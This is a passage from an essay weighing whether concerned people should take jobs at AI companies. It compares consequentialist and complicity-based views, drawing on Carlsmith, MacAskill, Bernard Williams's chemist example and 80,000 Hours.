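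The argument is stronger when the person who would otherwise take the job cares less about safety. One of Ellen's critics pointed out that if worried people refuse these jobs, companies will fill up with people who aren't worried, leaving nobody to object or blow the whistle. He thought this might even justify taking jobs that make models more capable, since managers can dismiss a safety specialist's fears more easily than an engineer's. For this to work, the engineer would have to speak up and the managers would have to listen, and her work would be accelerating AI in the meantime.

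Ellen replied that treating the decision as an individual choice is too limiting. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses a job, but not a thousand. OpenAI's directors learned this in 2023 when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. If career advisers and safety researchers together treated AI companies as unacceptable employers, the companies would lose talent and respectability that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

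Carlsmith considered a version of this argument for companies, in which each should drop out of the race because all would be better off if everyone did. He rejected it because some competitors apparently intend to continue regardless. That is a good reason to doubt that one company's exit would persuade its rivals, but a weaker objection to a refusal by workers, who could deprive the reckless companies of staff too. No such refusal exists on a large scale so far, and a person deciding in 2026 can't assume that others will join her.

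### Can good uses of the money excuse the harm?

Some critics think no donation could make up for the harm of working in a damaging industry. The Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen who asked how much everyone in the mortgage securities business would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." He may be right about the industry as a whole, but a few people probably did most of the damage, so it doesn't follow that each clerk did more harm than her donations could make up for.

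A stronger objection applies even if the job does more good than harm overall. In one philosophical example, a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this would be wrong, even though more people would live. By the same reasoning, it is wrong for an engineer to endanger some people in order to help others.

MacAskill replied that many controversial jobs differ from the surgeon's case because they leave the supposed victims better off, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. He imagined Sophie working for an oil company. If her replacement would have caused as much carbon dioxide pollution, and her donations reduce emissions elsewhere, everyone faces less climate change, including the people her company harms.

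The reply applies to AI only when the money reduces the danger the job creates. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, and her donations to safety research lower it by three in ten million. Everyone she put at risk is then slightly safer overall. If she buys malaria nets instead, she has exposed eight billion people to a risk and helped a few thousand of them. The nets may prevent more deaths than her work causes on average, but most of the people she endangered get nothing, which makes her case much more like the surgeon's.

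Her figures are also guesses. If her work adds a risk of ten in ten million instead of one in ten million, she makes everyone less safe, and she has no way to observe which figure is right. MacAskill's oil engineer could at least measure carbon dioxide. An engineer who relies on this defense should therefore want the good her donations do to look much larger than the harm from her work. With AI safety funding at $1 billion and rising, donating $200,000 a year from her salary is unlikely to do that much good if her job is to make models more powerful.

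An absolute ban on harmful jobs isn't plausible either. Driving to work endangers pedestrians, and anyone with an ordinary pension probably owns shares in Google and Microsoft. 80,000 Hours calls it "too extreme and dogmatic" to say that nobody may ever risk harm as part of a plan to do good, but advises people to look hard for another way first. An AI engineer can usually find one, such as a job with a good salary at a company that uses AI in medicine without advancing AI itself.

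### Where consequences and integrity part ways

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should accept, because his family will have an income and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this answer missed something important about integrity, because George would be spending his life on a project he rejects, and his convictions can't simply be weighed along with the other consequences.

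George helps the world only if he does the job less well than his rival would. An engineer who joined an AI company for the same reason would have to work slowly on purpose and deceive her employer. A safety researcher is in a better position because she does good by doing her job well and can tell her colleagues why she is there.

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that other people are committing, and someone can be complicit without changing the outcome. 80,000 Hours gives the example that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it would still be wrong to shoot the victim first. A person who counts only consequences has trouble explaining why, beyond the damage to the shooter's character and the example it sets. Someone who cares about complicity will say that whoever shot first would be a killer, regardless of what the hitman was about to do.

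How complicit an AI employee is depends on how directly she contributes to the danger, whether she shares the company's purpose, and whether she could easily have worked elsewhere. An engineer who trains the largest models is more complicit than a researcher who tests them for dangerous abilities, and the researcher is more complicit than a cook at the company. Donating money doesn't make any of them less complicit, because it is a separate good deed.

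The same fact can support opposite conclusions under the two ways of judging. Carlsmith believes that his employer might help to cause human extinction. If we judge by consequences, that belief is a reason to want him there, since he will probably be more careful than someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it makes his position worse if we judge by complicity, because he can't say that he didn't know. He writes that a job at a harmful institution might be impermissible even if it has good results, and he doesn't try to settle the question in full. He relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows at AI companies are acting rightly. Many people would share that intuition, but it is weak evidence because it concerns people he knows and admires.

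A researcher who refuses every AI job to protect her integrity and then works on something unrelated has avoided complicity, but she hasn't made anyone safer. If she could have found a flaw that made a model dangerous, other people may be harmed because she refused. Someone who cares about complicity can accept this and still say that she had no duty to prevent every harm, only a duty not to take part. This argument is easier to accept about oil, where one engineer's absence changes very little, than about a danger that might kill everyone, including the people she refused to endanger.

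Both standards count against most jobs that make AI more powerful. The employee contributes directly to something she thinks may be catastrophic, and a typical salary no longer buys enough safety work to make up for it. The standards give different answers for safety jobs, where the work may reduce the danger while making the company look more respectable. Carlsmith's arrangement narrows the difference, because an employee who can publicly say that her company shouldn't be allowed to do what it's doing lends it less respectability. If she has to keep quiet to keep her job, her presence reassures the public about a danger she privately thinks is real.
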